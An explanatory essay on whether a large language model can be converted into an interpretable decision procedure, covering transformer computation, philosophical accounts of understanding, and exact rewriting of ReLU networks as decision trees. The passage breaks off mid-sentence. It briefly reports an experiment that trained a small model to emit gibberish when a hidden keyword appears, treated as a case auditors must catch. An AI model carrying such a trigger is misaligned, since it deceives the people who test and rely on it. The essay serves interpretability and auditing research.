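# What it means to understand a neural network, and whether a large language model can be converted into an interpretable decision procedure

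## What is to be converted, and into what

A large language model is a neural network that takes any stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Nearly all large language models use one design, the transformer. Two models of the same design and size differ only in a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. An automatic training process adjusts these numbers until the model's predictions fit a very large body of text, without a programmer deciding what any single number is for.

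The lists of parameters have become very long. Willison (2026), a software developer who tries out new models on his weblog, runs one with 27 billion parameters on his laptop and mentions two others, Qwen 3.8 Max with 2.4 trillion and Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion. Anyone who has such a list can run the model, but it is much less clear whether anyone can understand it. One way to make the question definite is to ask whether somebody could convert the list into a decision tree, a set of rules or a short program that a person can follow from the input to the answer. "Understand" has several competing senses here, but all of them concern people understanding the model. Whether the model understands language is an independent question.

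### How a transformer computes a prediction

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022), a report that gives the whole design in pseudocode, uses the example sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." The software first cuts the text into tokens. Single characters would work, but they make long sequences (36 tokens for this sentence). Whole words make shorter sequences, but they need an enormous vocabulary, which would still have no entry for a new word. Current models use common word segments such as "ing" and "pre", keep frequent words whole, and fall back on single characters. The example here is the first six words, "My grandma makes the best apple", and for simplicity each word is treated as one token.

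Each token's number in the vocabulary picks out a vector, a list of numbers that training has fixed for that token. The model adds a second vector for the token's position, because otherwise the rest of the model would process "grandma makes" and "makes grandma" identically. In Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers, each of which has two parts.

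The first part, attention, mixes information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "apple", the head compares the query of "apple" with the key of every token up to and including "apple" itself. Each comparison is an inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The head then turns the scores into mixing weights:

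weight of token *t* = exp(*q* · *k*ₜ / √*d*) / Σᵤ exp(*q* · *k*ᵤ / √*d*)

Here *q* is the query, *k*ₜ the key of token *t*, *d* the length of these vectors, and the sum runs over all the tokens compared. In an invented example with only three tokens, scaled scores of 2 for "grandma", 1 for "best" and 0 for "makes" would give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results, and another matrix brings the sum back to the full length. A layer has many heads that work in parallel, each with its own matrices. Training fixes the matrices, but the mixing weights depend on the text, so the same head may draw mostly on "grandma" in one sentence and on a comma in the next.

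The second part, the feed-forward unit, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix. In the simplest version, the function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and changes negative ones to zero.

Neither part replaces the vector it started from. Each adds its output to it:

vector after the layer = vector before + attention output + feed-forward output

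Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the last position (here "apple"), which is the only one that can draw on the whole text. One more matrix turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the same exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. These might be 0.8 for "pie", 0.05 for "crumble", and a tiny amount for each of the thousands of others.

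Recent models change some of the components but keep the same overall structure. According to Willison, Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each prediction and replaces some of the attention with a variant that needs less computation.

### The weights as an algorithm

Phuong and Hutter specify a GPT-style model, including its training and use, in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode. Karpathy does the same in *microgpt* with 200 lines of Python and no dependencies, and adds that "Everything else is just efficiency." Such a program and a set of weights together fully specify what the network does on all possible inputs, as Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. In that sense, an explicit and complete decision procedure already exists, and a person with enough time could carry it out by hand.

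Qwen3.6-27B uses nearly all of its 27 billion parameters for every token, with roughly one multiplication for each. At one multiplication per second, the person would need about 850 years to compute the next token. What the model has learned, including whatever makes "pie" likely after "apple", is in the weights, and the short program contains almost none of it. With other weights, the same program would continue French text or chess games.

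Even someone who finished the calculation would have billions of unlabelled intermediate results, some of which may have no meaning on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the residual stream, and adjust every matrix that touches it to match, without altering the model's behaviour. The rotation changes the numbers in each vector but not the function the model computes, so a single entry need not stand for anything by itself. They compare their work to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code, and they expect the form that is easiest to read to differ from the form that runs fastest.

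*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how the additive structure allows the prediction to be split exactly into a sum of contributions, one from each component. After allowing for a rescaling step before the output, one can state how much a particular head raised the score of "pie". This shows where the score came from but not why the head produced that output, because the head's own input was the sum of everything before it.

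In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can read another network's weights directly. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Astra worked out from the weights alone that a small network played Pong. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, and Astra named the right game in all 12 attempts. They then trained networks on three games of their own. Astra recovered where things are on the board but mostly missed how the game works. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, for example, it found all nine holes but got wrong which action whacks the mole.

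Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found something similar with Claude Opus 5.5 and small image classifiers. When he changed the order of a network's outputs, Claude still identified which four belonged together, but it named them according to the familiar order and got all four names wrong. Ahmed ran most of his tests only once, and the game networks and image classifiers in these experiments are far smaller than a large language model. Even so, recognising what a network is for seems much easier than explaining how it computes its answers.

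### Forms a conversion could take

The decision tree is the form that most people have in mind when they ask for a model they can follow. It is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, until a leaf gives the output. A toy tree for the example sentence:

```
Is the last word "apple"?
  yes: Does "grandma" or "oven" occur earlier?
         yes: predict "pie"
         no:  predict "juice"
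  no:  predict "the"
```

This tree is useless as a language model, and a tree that worked as one would need a probability for every token at each leaf. But the two answers on the path fully explain why it predicts "pie" after "My grandma makes the best apple", and the reader can ignore the rest of the tree.

Two variants of the ordinary decision tree are relevant to neural networks. In an oblique decision tree, each question compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, much as a single unit of a network does. In a decision diagram, different paths can rejoin and share later questions, so those questions don't have to be repeated on each path.

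A decision tree can be rewritten as a set of rules, one for each path from the root to a leaf, such as "if the last word is 'apple' and 'oven' occurs earlier, predict 'pie'". A person can check one rule without the others if the rules do not overlap or if a fixed order determines which one takes precedence.

An automaton reads text token by token and is always in one of a finite number of states. It needs only two states to track whether a quotation is open, and each quotation mark switches it from one to the other. For nested brackets, it needs a separate state for every depth. A program has variables and loops, so it can handle any depth in a few lines by adding one to a counter at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket.

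The length of a conversion therefore depends on the form as well as on the network. For example, to decide whether a text of fixed length has more opening than closing brackets, a tree that can test only one position at a time needs a vast number of paths. An oblique tree needs only one test, because the difference between the two counts is a weighted sum. But that test involves every position at once, and if its weights were a few hundred unequal numbers instead of plus one and minus one, it would be no easier to read than the network.

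A very simple model can also be converted into a plain lookup table. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the current token's embedding goes straight to the output matrix. Multiplying the embedding and output matrices gives a table of which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"), and this table is the entire model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would have 2.5 billion entries, each readable but too many for anyone to survey.

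### What a claimed conversion covers

People who say that a network "is" a decision tree, or that someone has "extracted" a program from one, may mean very different things. Three questions distinguish these claims.

An exact conversion agrees with the network on every input in a stated range. An approximate one agrees on some share of inputs from some source, and the claim means little unless it gives both the share and the source. Goworek and colleagues describe a small network that plays the game Breakout. Astra wrote its weights, then Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, working separately, each translated them back into a Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Agreement on a sample, however large, doesn't prove that a conversion is exact, but the units that decide this network's move are always either fully on or fully off, so the programs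 match it even on boards that could never occur in play. A second network, which Opus 5.5 wrote with much smaller weights, can be translated exactly into rules only for boards that can occur.

It also needs an output. These programs reproduce the chosen move. For a language model, matching the most probable token is a much weaker achievement than matching the probabilities of all tokens.

The Breakout result justifies only limited optimism. Astra designed a strategy first and then encoded it in the network, so only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues contrast this with a network that learned a game by training, where nearly every weight is in use.

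A conversion can cover the whole model or a single behaviour. An account of how a language model closes brackets could be perfect and still leave out everything else the model does. That is fine for some purposes but may not be for an auditor, as another of the Turing Institute experiments suggests. The team trained a small language model to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears. A correct account of how that model handles ordinary sentences would miss the behaviour an auditor most needs to know about. An approximate conversion of the whole model would also miss it if the sample used to test the conversion never contained the keyword.

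The converted procedure could describe one prediction or a whole generated text. Each run of a transformer produces probabilities for a single next token. To generate a text, software picks a token, adds it to the input and runs the model again. *Failure by Interference* (2025) explains that the token is usually picked at random according to the probabilities, or else by taking the most probable one. This loop is trivial to convert, but errors build up in it. A surrogate that picks the same token as the model 99% of the time will reproduce a 100-token text only about 37% of the time, if the errors are independent.

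The text a model has already written is part of its next input, so it can work through in written steps a problem it often gets wrong when it must answer at once. Willison had Qwen3.8-27B add numbers of up to 13 digits and give the sum in words. With its written reasoning switched off, it was right in 1,195 of 5,070 attempts. With the same weights, it was right in 167 of 169 when it could first write out its working, lining up the digits and carrying. A tree for a single prediction would describe only one step of that working. To the extent that the written steps determine the answer, the method of addition would show up only over many predictions.

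### Features, circuits and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the research that looks for the causal steps inside a network. Two of the concepts it relies on are features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes along the way) rather than as a single activation. A circuit is a small part of the network that is enough to produce one behaviour. Astra's Breakout network has clean examples of both, which training seldom produces. Four of its units represent a feature, the column where the ball will land. Together with two units that track the ball's direction and a second layer that moves the paddle, they form a circuit that makes up nearly the whole network.

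An intervention changes a value inside the network to see how the output changes. A researcher could run the model on "My grandma makes the best apple", replace the vector at "grandma" in some middle layer with the vector at "mechanic" from "My mechanic makes the best apple", and then run the remaining layers. If the probability of "pie" falls, the information at that position affected the prediction. Observation alone cannot establish this, because a network may contain readable information about grandmothers and baking that no later layer uses.

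## Conceptual analysis: what people mean by understanding a network

Two researchers can agree on every measurement of a network, including the result of every intervention, and still disagree about whether anyone understands it. In the workshop talk *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, Yarkoni called the common claim that we understand very little about networks' representations "mysterian", surprising and troubling. Part of this disagreement is probably about the word "understand". People who use it have different tests in mind, and a decision tree can pass one of them and fail another.

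### Transparency and after-the-fact explanation

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that machine-learning papers often called models interpretable without defining the term. He found two competing ideas behind it, transparency and explanation after the fact. Transparency concerns how a model works, and it can apply to the whole model (simulatability), its parts (decomposability) or the algorithm that trained it. Explanation after the fact gives people useful information about a prediction without necessarily showing how the model arrived at it.

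A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he expects the ambiguity to span only several orders of magnitude because human capacity is so limited. A large language model is not simulatable whether the limit is an hour or a decade, because computing one token of Qwen3.6-27B by hand would take about 850 years.

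The number of nodes in a decision tree can grow much faster than the length of a path from the root to a leaf, so Lipton suggests splitting simulatability into two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. In a balanced tree with a billion leaves, for example, 30 yes-or-no questions are enough to reach any leaf, because each answer halves the number of remaining leaves (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion). A person could answer them in a few minutes, but reading all the questions in the tree, at one per second, would take more than 30 years.

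Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters, so a person can work through it on paper. In an ordered list of ten thousand rules, a reader checking whether rule 9,000 applies may first have to confirm that none of the 8,999 earlier rules does. So converting a language model into a tree would not, on its own, make it transparent.

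Decomposability requires that every input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a tree node that stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Whether a model passes this test doesn't depend on its length. An oblique tree with ten questions is easy to simulate, but it fails if each question gives different weights to hundreds of inputs. Even a weight that looks meaningful can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Language models fail the test at the level of single activations because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, one can rotate the residual stream without changing what the model does. Researchers who look for features hope to find larger units that pass the test.

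Transparency of the learning algorithm is a property of the training process. For linear models, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Deep learning has no such guarantee. Lipton adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency, and that if they are interpretable at all, it is because they can explain themselves afterwards.

After-the-fact explanations include verbal justifications, pictures of what a network has learned, maps of the pixels that most influenced a decision, and lists of similar cases ("this tumour looks like these others"). They can be useful, and they don't require replacing an accurate model with a simpler one. But Lipton warns that they can be plausible but wrong. He describes a system in which one model plays a game and a second model puts the first model's strategy into words. Because the second model learned from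 explanations by human players, its output may match what a human would say rather than the real reason for the move. A map of influential pixels may also change completely when a single pixel changes.

### Compact descriptions

In 2019 Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording proposed that understanding something requires a compact description of it. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, and a person who knows them understands how to play. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, although networks play it better than any human.

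Lillicrap and Kording contrast a trained network with the recipe for training it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its millions of weights contain what it has learned about many types of object in many scenes. They conclude that such a network is far easier to understand through the code that makes it than through its connections or the responses of its units. They conjecture that the rules by which a brain develops and learns may likewise be easier to understand than the resulting brain.

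The argument shows only that nobody has a compact description of a trained network, not that none exists. Lillicrap and Kording concede that someone may yet find one. Ruling that out would require a different kind of evidence, such as measurements of how much a model stores.

What counts as compact is also unclear, because the number of rules needed depends on which concepts the reader already has. A natural set of rules for tic-tac-toe is to complete a line if you can, block your opponent's line if you must, and otherwise take the centre, then a corner, then an edge. A player who follows these rules can still lose. If the opponent holds two opposite corners and the player, already in the centre, takes a third, the opponent can take the last corner and threaten two lines at once. Fixing the rules requires the concept of a double threat, which can simply be named to an experienced player but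 must be explained to a beginner.

The more serious problem is that compactness isn't sufficient for understanding, though it may be necessary. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. If the computation is exactly repeatable, the training program and its random seed determine every weight of the final network. Together they are a very short description of a superhuman Go player, but they don't help anyone see why a move is good, because the only way to get from this description to a move is to run the entire training.

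The recipe for training a network is short and its steps are clear, but we still have to run it to find out what it makes, which weakens the claim that we understand it. In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, a short reply to Lillicrap and Kording, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) argue that we understand networks only if, when someone tells us that the best model for a task has 100 layers, we can answer that 101 would be better. That test is too strict, since engineers understand bridges without being able to name the best possible one. But it does show that someone can read the training code without being able to foresee what it will produce. Lipton makes a similar point when he remarks that deep learning lacks algorithmic transparency.

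### Compression that a person can use

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's dictum "comprehension is compression" is nearly right. Kepler greatly advanced our understanding of the planets by reducing two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations to three laws. But a stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand, without helping anyone understand the planets better.

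The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that understanding is a kind of compression. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises his view as the claim that people understand a subject better if they can generate more information about it from less memorised information. Queloz and Beckmann prefer to call compression a by-product of understanding. In their view, someone who understands a domain has a mental model of how its parts depend on one another, and doesn't need to memorise what the model lets them predict.

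They also offer an explanation for why people prize very short accounts. We use signs of understanding to decide whom to trust and learn from, so it helps if people can show their understanding in a conversation and teach it in one sitting. A system trained only to predict accurately is under no such pressure. Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, which predicts very well but is too complex for people to read. On this view, a language model might have compressed its training text very well and still contain nothing like Kepler's laws.

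Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the compression idea to explanations of networks. An explanation should be shorter than the behaviour it accounts for, as an equation and a starting position are shorter than a long table of a pendulum's movements. They add that a zip file doesn't obviously give more understanding than the original file, so an explanation has to compress the behaviour in a way that helps a person understand it. What helps depends on the person's concepts and purposes. This deals with the AlphaZero example, but it also means nobody can judge an explanation by its length alone.

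### Levels of description and two kinds of faithfulness

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers how the hardware carries out those steps. For a pocket calculator, "it adds numbers" is a computational description, "it adds column by column and carries" is an algorithmic one, and an account of the transistors is an implementation-level one.

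Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a neural network's matrix multiplications, and the chips that perform them, at the implementation level, and they say that we formally know essentially everything about that level. The philosopher Kathleen Creel draws a related distinction for complex software between knowing its algorithm, knowing how the code realises that algorithm, and knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion. Someone with a language model's weights can inspect the code and record every number in a run without knowing what the algorithm is, in Marr's and Creel's sense.

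A network can be converted into a form that gives the right outputs but uses the wrong algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the steps inside the model. For example, one program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* by keeping a running total, while another computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2. They agree on every input, so the formula is a behaviourally faithful account of the first program, but it misdescribes how that program works. Intervening on the running total exposes the error, because adding 10 to it halfway through raises the answer by 10, and nothing in the formula corresponds to this change.

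They define an explanation of a network as faithful, for inputs from a stated source, to the extent that the intermediate values *s*ᵢ it gives for each layer *i* closely match the model's activations *x*ᵢ. A full record of the calculation satisfies this perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a record even amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but they don't consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. So explanatory faithfulness can rule out explanations that describe the wrong process, but choosing among the rest still requires some measure of brevity or readability.

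A researcher who describes an intermediate step in words must also justify that description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose a researcher claims that certain activations in the sentence about grandma's apple represent "baking". First, it must be possible to tell from the activations whether the text is about baking. Second, the model must use this information, so that its predictions get worse when the researcher removes it. Third, it must be possible for the activations to be wrong. If the researcher copies them into a sentence about car repair, the model should treat that sentence as if it were about baking.

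All of this assumes that the network contains a definite process for an explanation to be faithful to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that it does, and they adapt an argument from the philosophy of science, which says it would be a miracle if our best theories made so many correct new predictions and were nowhere near the truth. They argue that it would likewise be a miracle if networks did so well on new inputs and their internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world. This gives some reason to expect structure, but not much to expect simple structure. They acknowledge that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty heuristics, and a faithful explanation of such a network would be a long list of heuristics.

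Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They point to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that researchers train to break activations down into candidate features. Depending on the settings, one broad feature may split into several narrower ones, and no principle determines which version is correct. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, none of which is the one real level, and they don't regard this as a failure. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This is compatible with much of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi want, because several descriptions of the same network, at different levels of detail, could survive interventions while many others would not.

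How much detail an explanation needs is a matter of choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". At the suggestion of the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose, they extend it to include the metric that defines precision. For example, an account of the Turing Institute's gibberish-producing model that leaves out the keyword could be nearly perfect on average but fail completely when judged by its worst case. Average accuracy may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model roughly, but not for someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) similarly argues that values other than the pursuit of knowledge help determine when the opacity of a scientific model is a problem.

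### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

A faithful explanation is of no use if its steps involve concepts that no person can grasp. The assumption that this won't happen is a conjecture, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable intelligence, and in its weak form, most of it. A suitable intelligence is one that has "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class", and they leave defining such a class to future work. They model the idea on computing, where any universal machine can simulate any other. Perhaps some minds can similarly understand any mind of the same class, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids.

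Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they give no arguments that the principle is true. They take it seriously because of its implications. If most of a model's important concepts are beyond human understanding, mechanistic interpretability can't succeed, and its researchers should reconsider their work. If the principle is true, anything that machines discover can become human knowledge. Otherwise, people might live in a world that depends on knowledge no human has.

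They do describe two ways it could turn out to be true. Networks might come to share our concepts as they grow, because they learn from the same world. Or their concepts might stay different but be learnable, as a student learns the concepts of a new science. The evidence so far is thin. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* treats the question as open, and cites McGrath and colleagues, who found in 2021 that a broad range of human chess concepts appears inside AlphaZero as it trains. This supports the idea of shared concepts, but only for one game that humans have long written about. It doesn't establish what else the network represents, or in particular whether AlphaZero beats human players because of the concepts it shares with them.

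The principle would be refuted by what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which a model relies on but which cannot be translated into human terms. A few of them would refute the strong form, but the weak form would fail only if they accounted for most of the important behaviour. Either refutation would be hard to obtain in practice, because the principle claims that explanations exist, not that anyone can find them. Years of failed attempts to find them would therefore be only weak evidence against it. A refutation would require a proof, or at least a strong general argument, that no translation is possible.

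The principle also needs a limit on the length of an explanation. Otherwise it would be trivially true, because the full calculation by hand would count as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that the length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not depend on the number of examples. This restriction is weak. For a model with 27 billion parameters, an explanation whose length is the square root of that number would have about 164,000 characters, the length of a short book. An explanation whose length is that number to the power 0.9 would also satisfy the condition, and it would have about 2.4 billion characters. Whether Explanatory Optimism is an interesting claim about language models therefore depends on how long an explanation can be, and nobody has set a specific limit.

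### Understanding as the ability to predict and intervene

Many philosophers of science define understanding by what it enables people to do. Queloz and Beckmann's survey of this literature includes the abilities to make reliable predictions, give principled explanations, and handle new and hypothetical cases. The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. This suggests a practical test of whether someone understands a network: they should be able to predict roughly how it will respond to an unfamiliar kind of input without running it.

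If de Regt did not exclude exact calculation, having a second copy of the weights would count as perfectly understanding the first, since the copy predicts every output. Williams and colleagues add intervention to the list of abilities. A person who knows which components produce a behaviour should be able to say how to change that behaviour and what else would change with it.

One of Lipton's examples shows why this ability is useful. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct in the hospital records, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. If the hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would receive less of it, and the prediction would become false. Testing the model's accuracy on the old records would not reveal this, but a doctor who could see that the model treats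 asthma as lowering the risk of death would probably notice the problem.

One might object that people can control a system they don't understand. A company can train a chatbot to stop giving a certain kind of answer without knowing which computation changed. But the company could not say in advance what else the training would affect, so it has only part of the ability in question. This suggests that understanding comes in degrees, and that the relevant evidence is a record of predictions made before the results were known.

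Queloz and Beckmann object to the view, held by the philosophers Robert Brandom and Philipp Koralus, that understanding is competence. They argue that competence is what a person succeeds in doing, while understanding is the organisation of mind that makes competence robust. Observers usually see only a small part of a person's competence, often under routine conditions. Someone might correctly predict a thousand outputs of a language model from a rule of thumb that fails on the next one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise a similar worry about any account based only on inputs and outputs. There are too many possible inputs to cover individually, so such an account must either leave out large parts of the input space or lump different cases together. The ability view therefore works best when combined with explanatory faithfulness. A successful prediction is better evidence of understanding if it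 follows from an account of the mechanism, and better still if it concerns an intervention that nobody has tried.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that choosing an opaque model over a simple one need not prevent scientists from explaining or understanding a phenomenon. She considers "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, a greater obstacle than opacity. For example, a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can help doctors understand the disease, even though they can't follow its calculations, if medical research independently supports a connection between the appearance of a mole and the disease. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares such networks to the highly idealised toy models that scientists use in other fields. Jensen (2026) explains in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*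 that, on Sullivan's account, a network shows only how a phenomenon could come about as long as the link is uncertain.

But this thesis is about understanding diseases, or whatever else a model is about, and does not imply that the doctors understand the network. Even for Sullivan's purpose, they need to know which high-level features the network relies on, because one that responds to a ruler lying next to the mole has no useful link to cancer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further, holding that people cannot gain explanatory knowledge from a model without understanding the reasons for its predictions. The distinction between understanding a subject and understanding the network is especially important for language models, since a person may learn a great deal of chemistry from a chatbot without learning anything about how it works.

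### The tests applied to three models

The small tree in the table has a few questions in plain words, and a person can read all of it. The large tree is balanced and has a billion leaves, and its questions are also in plain words. The language model is about the size of Qwen3.6-27B.

| Test | Small tree | Tree with a billion leaves | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person go through the whole model? | Yes | No, reading it would take decades | No |
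| Can a person work out one prediction by hand? | Yes | Yes, in about 30 questions | No, one token would take centuries |
| Does each part have an intuitive meaning? | Yes | Yes, taken one at a time | Not at the level of single activations; perhaps at the level of features |
| Does the training algorithm come with guarantees? | Depends on the algorithm | Depends on the algorithm | No |
| Are after-the-fact explanations available? | Yes, but nobody needs them | Yes, and the path itself can serve as one | Yes, but they may be false |
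| Is there a compact description? | Yes, the tree itself | Only if the leaves follow some simpler pattern | Of the training recipe, yes; nobody has one of the trained model |
| Which of Marr's levels do we know? | All three | The steps, but perhaps not what they achieve overall | The implementation, and little of the algorithm |
| What would be explanatorily faithful? | The tree itself | The tree itself, though it may be unfaithful to a network it imitates | The full record of a calculation, which nobody can use, or a shorter account that survives interventions |
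| Can a person predict the effect of a new input or a change without running the model? | Yes | For one path at a time; for the whole, only if there is a pattern | For some behaviours at most |

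## Mathematical constructions: networks rewritten exactly as trees

Lipton warned that a large tree can be harder to follow than a compact network, but this leaves open whether a given network has an equivalent tree. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, claims that every network has a tree that reproduces it exactly, whatever activation function the network uses (the simple function, such as ReLU, that each unit applies to its weighted sum). This is correct for ReLU networks, and the construction is short.

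### One question per unit

For a unit with weighted sum *z*, ReLU(*z*) = *a* · *z*, where *a* is 1 if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. If *W*₀ and *W*₁ are the weights of the first two layers and *x* is the input, then

*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₀*x*) = *W*₁*A*₀*W*₀*x*

where *A*₀ is a matrix with the ones and zeros of the first layer on its diagonal. Each unit of the first layer corresponds to a yes-or-no question: is its weighted sum positive? The answers fix *A*₀, and *W*₁*A*₀*W*₀ is then a single matrix that applies directly to the input. Its rows supply the questions for the second layer, and the answers to those fix the matrix for the third. After the last question, the whole network has collapsed into one linear formula, which goes into the leaf. Since the questions are about weighted sums of the inputs, the result is an oblique decision tree.

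Two units are enough to see this. Suppose a network has the inputs *x* and *y* and computes

*u* = ReLU(*x* − *y*)

output = ReLU(*y* + *u* − 1)

The second unit receives *y* directly as well as *u*, and Aytekin's construction allows such skip connections. The first question is whether *x* is greater than *y*. If it is not, *u* is zero and the second unit's sum is *y* − 1. If it is, the sum is *y* + (*x* − *y*) − 1, which is *x* − 1. The tree is therefore:

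```
Is x > y?
  yes: Is x > 1?
         yes: output x − 1
         no:  output 0
  no:  Is y > 1?
         yes: output y − 1
         no:  output 0
```

The tree shows more clearly than the two formulas that the network computes how far the larger number exceeds 1. But the conversion turns the second unit, which the network stores once, into two different questions. Jaakkola and Lee make the same point in reverse in *Locally Constant Networks*, showing that *M* units can represent an oblique tree with 2^*M* leaves because the branches share parameters.

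Aytekin presents the conversion as an algorithm. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, prove that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree, with a linear formula at each leaf, that gives the same output for every possible input. They add that the tree "allows us to fully comprehend the global behaviour of the network". That doesn't follow from the theorem, which puts no limit on the size of the tree, and they say that finding and storing all its regions is a challenge.

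Aytekin's own first example is small enough to comprehend. He trained a network with four hidden units on 5,000 pairs of numbers to compute *y* = *x*² for *x* between −2.5 and 2.5. Its units are "leaky" ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by 0.3 instead of replacing them with zero, so each still has two cases. Four questions give 2⁴ = 16 leaves, but many of the paths contradict themselves. Once the tree has established that *x* is below −1.16, for instance, it need not ask whether *x* is below 0.32. With the contradictory paths gone, five leaves remain:

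| Range of *x* | Formula at the leaf |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67*x* − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00*x* − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37*x* − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55*x* + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47*x* − 2.83 |

Here the tree provides the kind of understanding that people hope for from a conversion. Aytekin concludes from the table that the network has missed the symmetry of *x*², since its boundaries are not symmetrical around zero, and that it must become inaccurate far from zero. Given 10, it returns about 32 instead of 100. The table also shows that the network returns about −0.23 around *x* = 0.11, although no square is negative.

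### Impossible and unused branches

The problem is the tree's size. A network with *N* hidden ReLU units has a tree with 2^*N* leaves before pruning, and Aytekin admits that a first layer of only 64 filters (the units of a convolutional network, which processes images) produces at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 quintillion. He calls that intractable but gives two ways to prune the tree. The first is to remove paths whose conditions contradict each other, as in the example above. The second is to remove leaves that no training example reaches and treat any later input that would land there as invalid.

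Only the first kind of pruning keeps the conversion exact. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, automated this pruning for networks that control simple simulated machines. Before adding a question to the tree, their program uses linear programming to check whether the answer can differ among the inputs that reach that point. If it can't, the program leaves the question out. The networks for driving a car up a hill had two inputs (the car's position and speed), and those for balancing a pole on a cart had four. The program converted each network in less than a minute. Proving that the car would reach the top was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the original network, and the corresponding proof for the pole was up to twice as fast.

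The second kind of pruning, which removes unused leaves, produces a tree that agrees with the network only on inputs that follow the same paths as the training data. In another of Aytekin's toy examples, where a network separates two crescent-shaped groups of points, some regions contain no training data, but the network still gives an answer there. Anyone who wants to know how the network behaves in unfamiliar situations needs the leaves for those regions.

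### A million pieces from 40 units

One function defeats both kinds of pruning. Two ReLU units can compute

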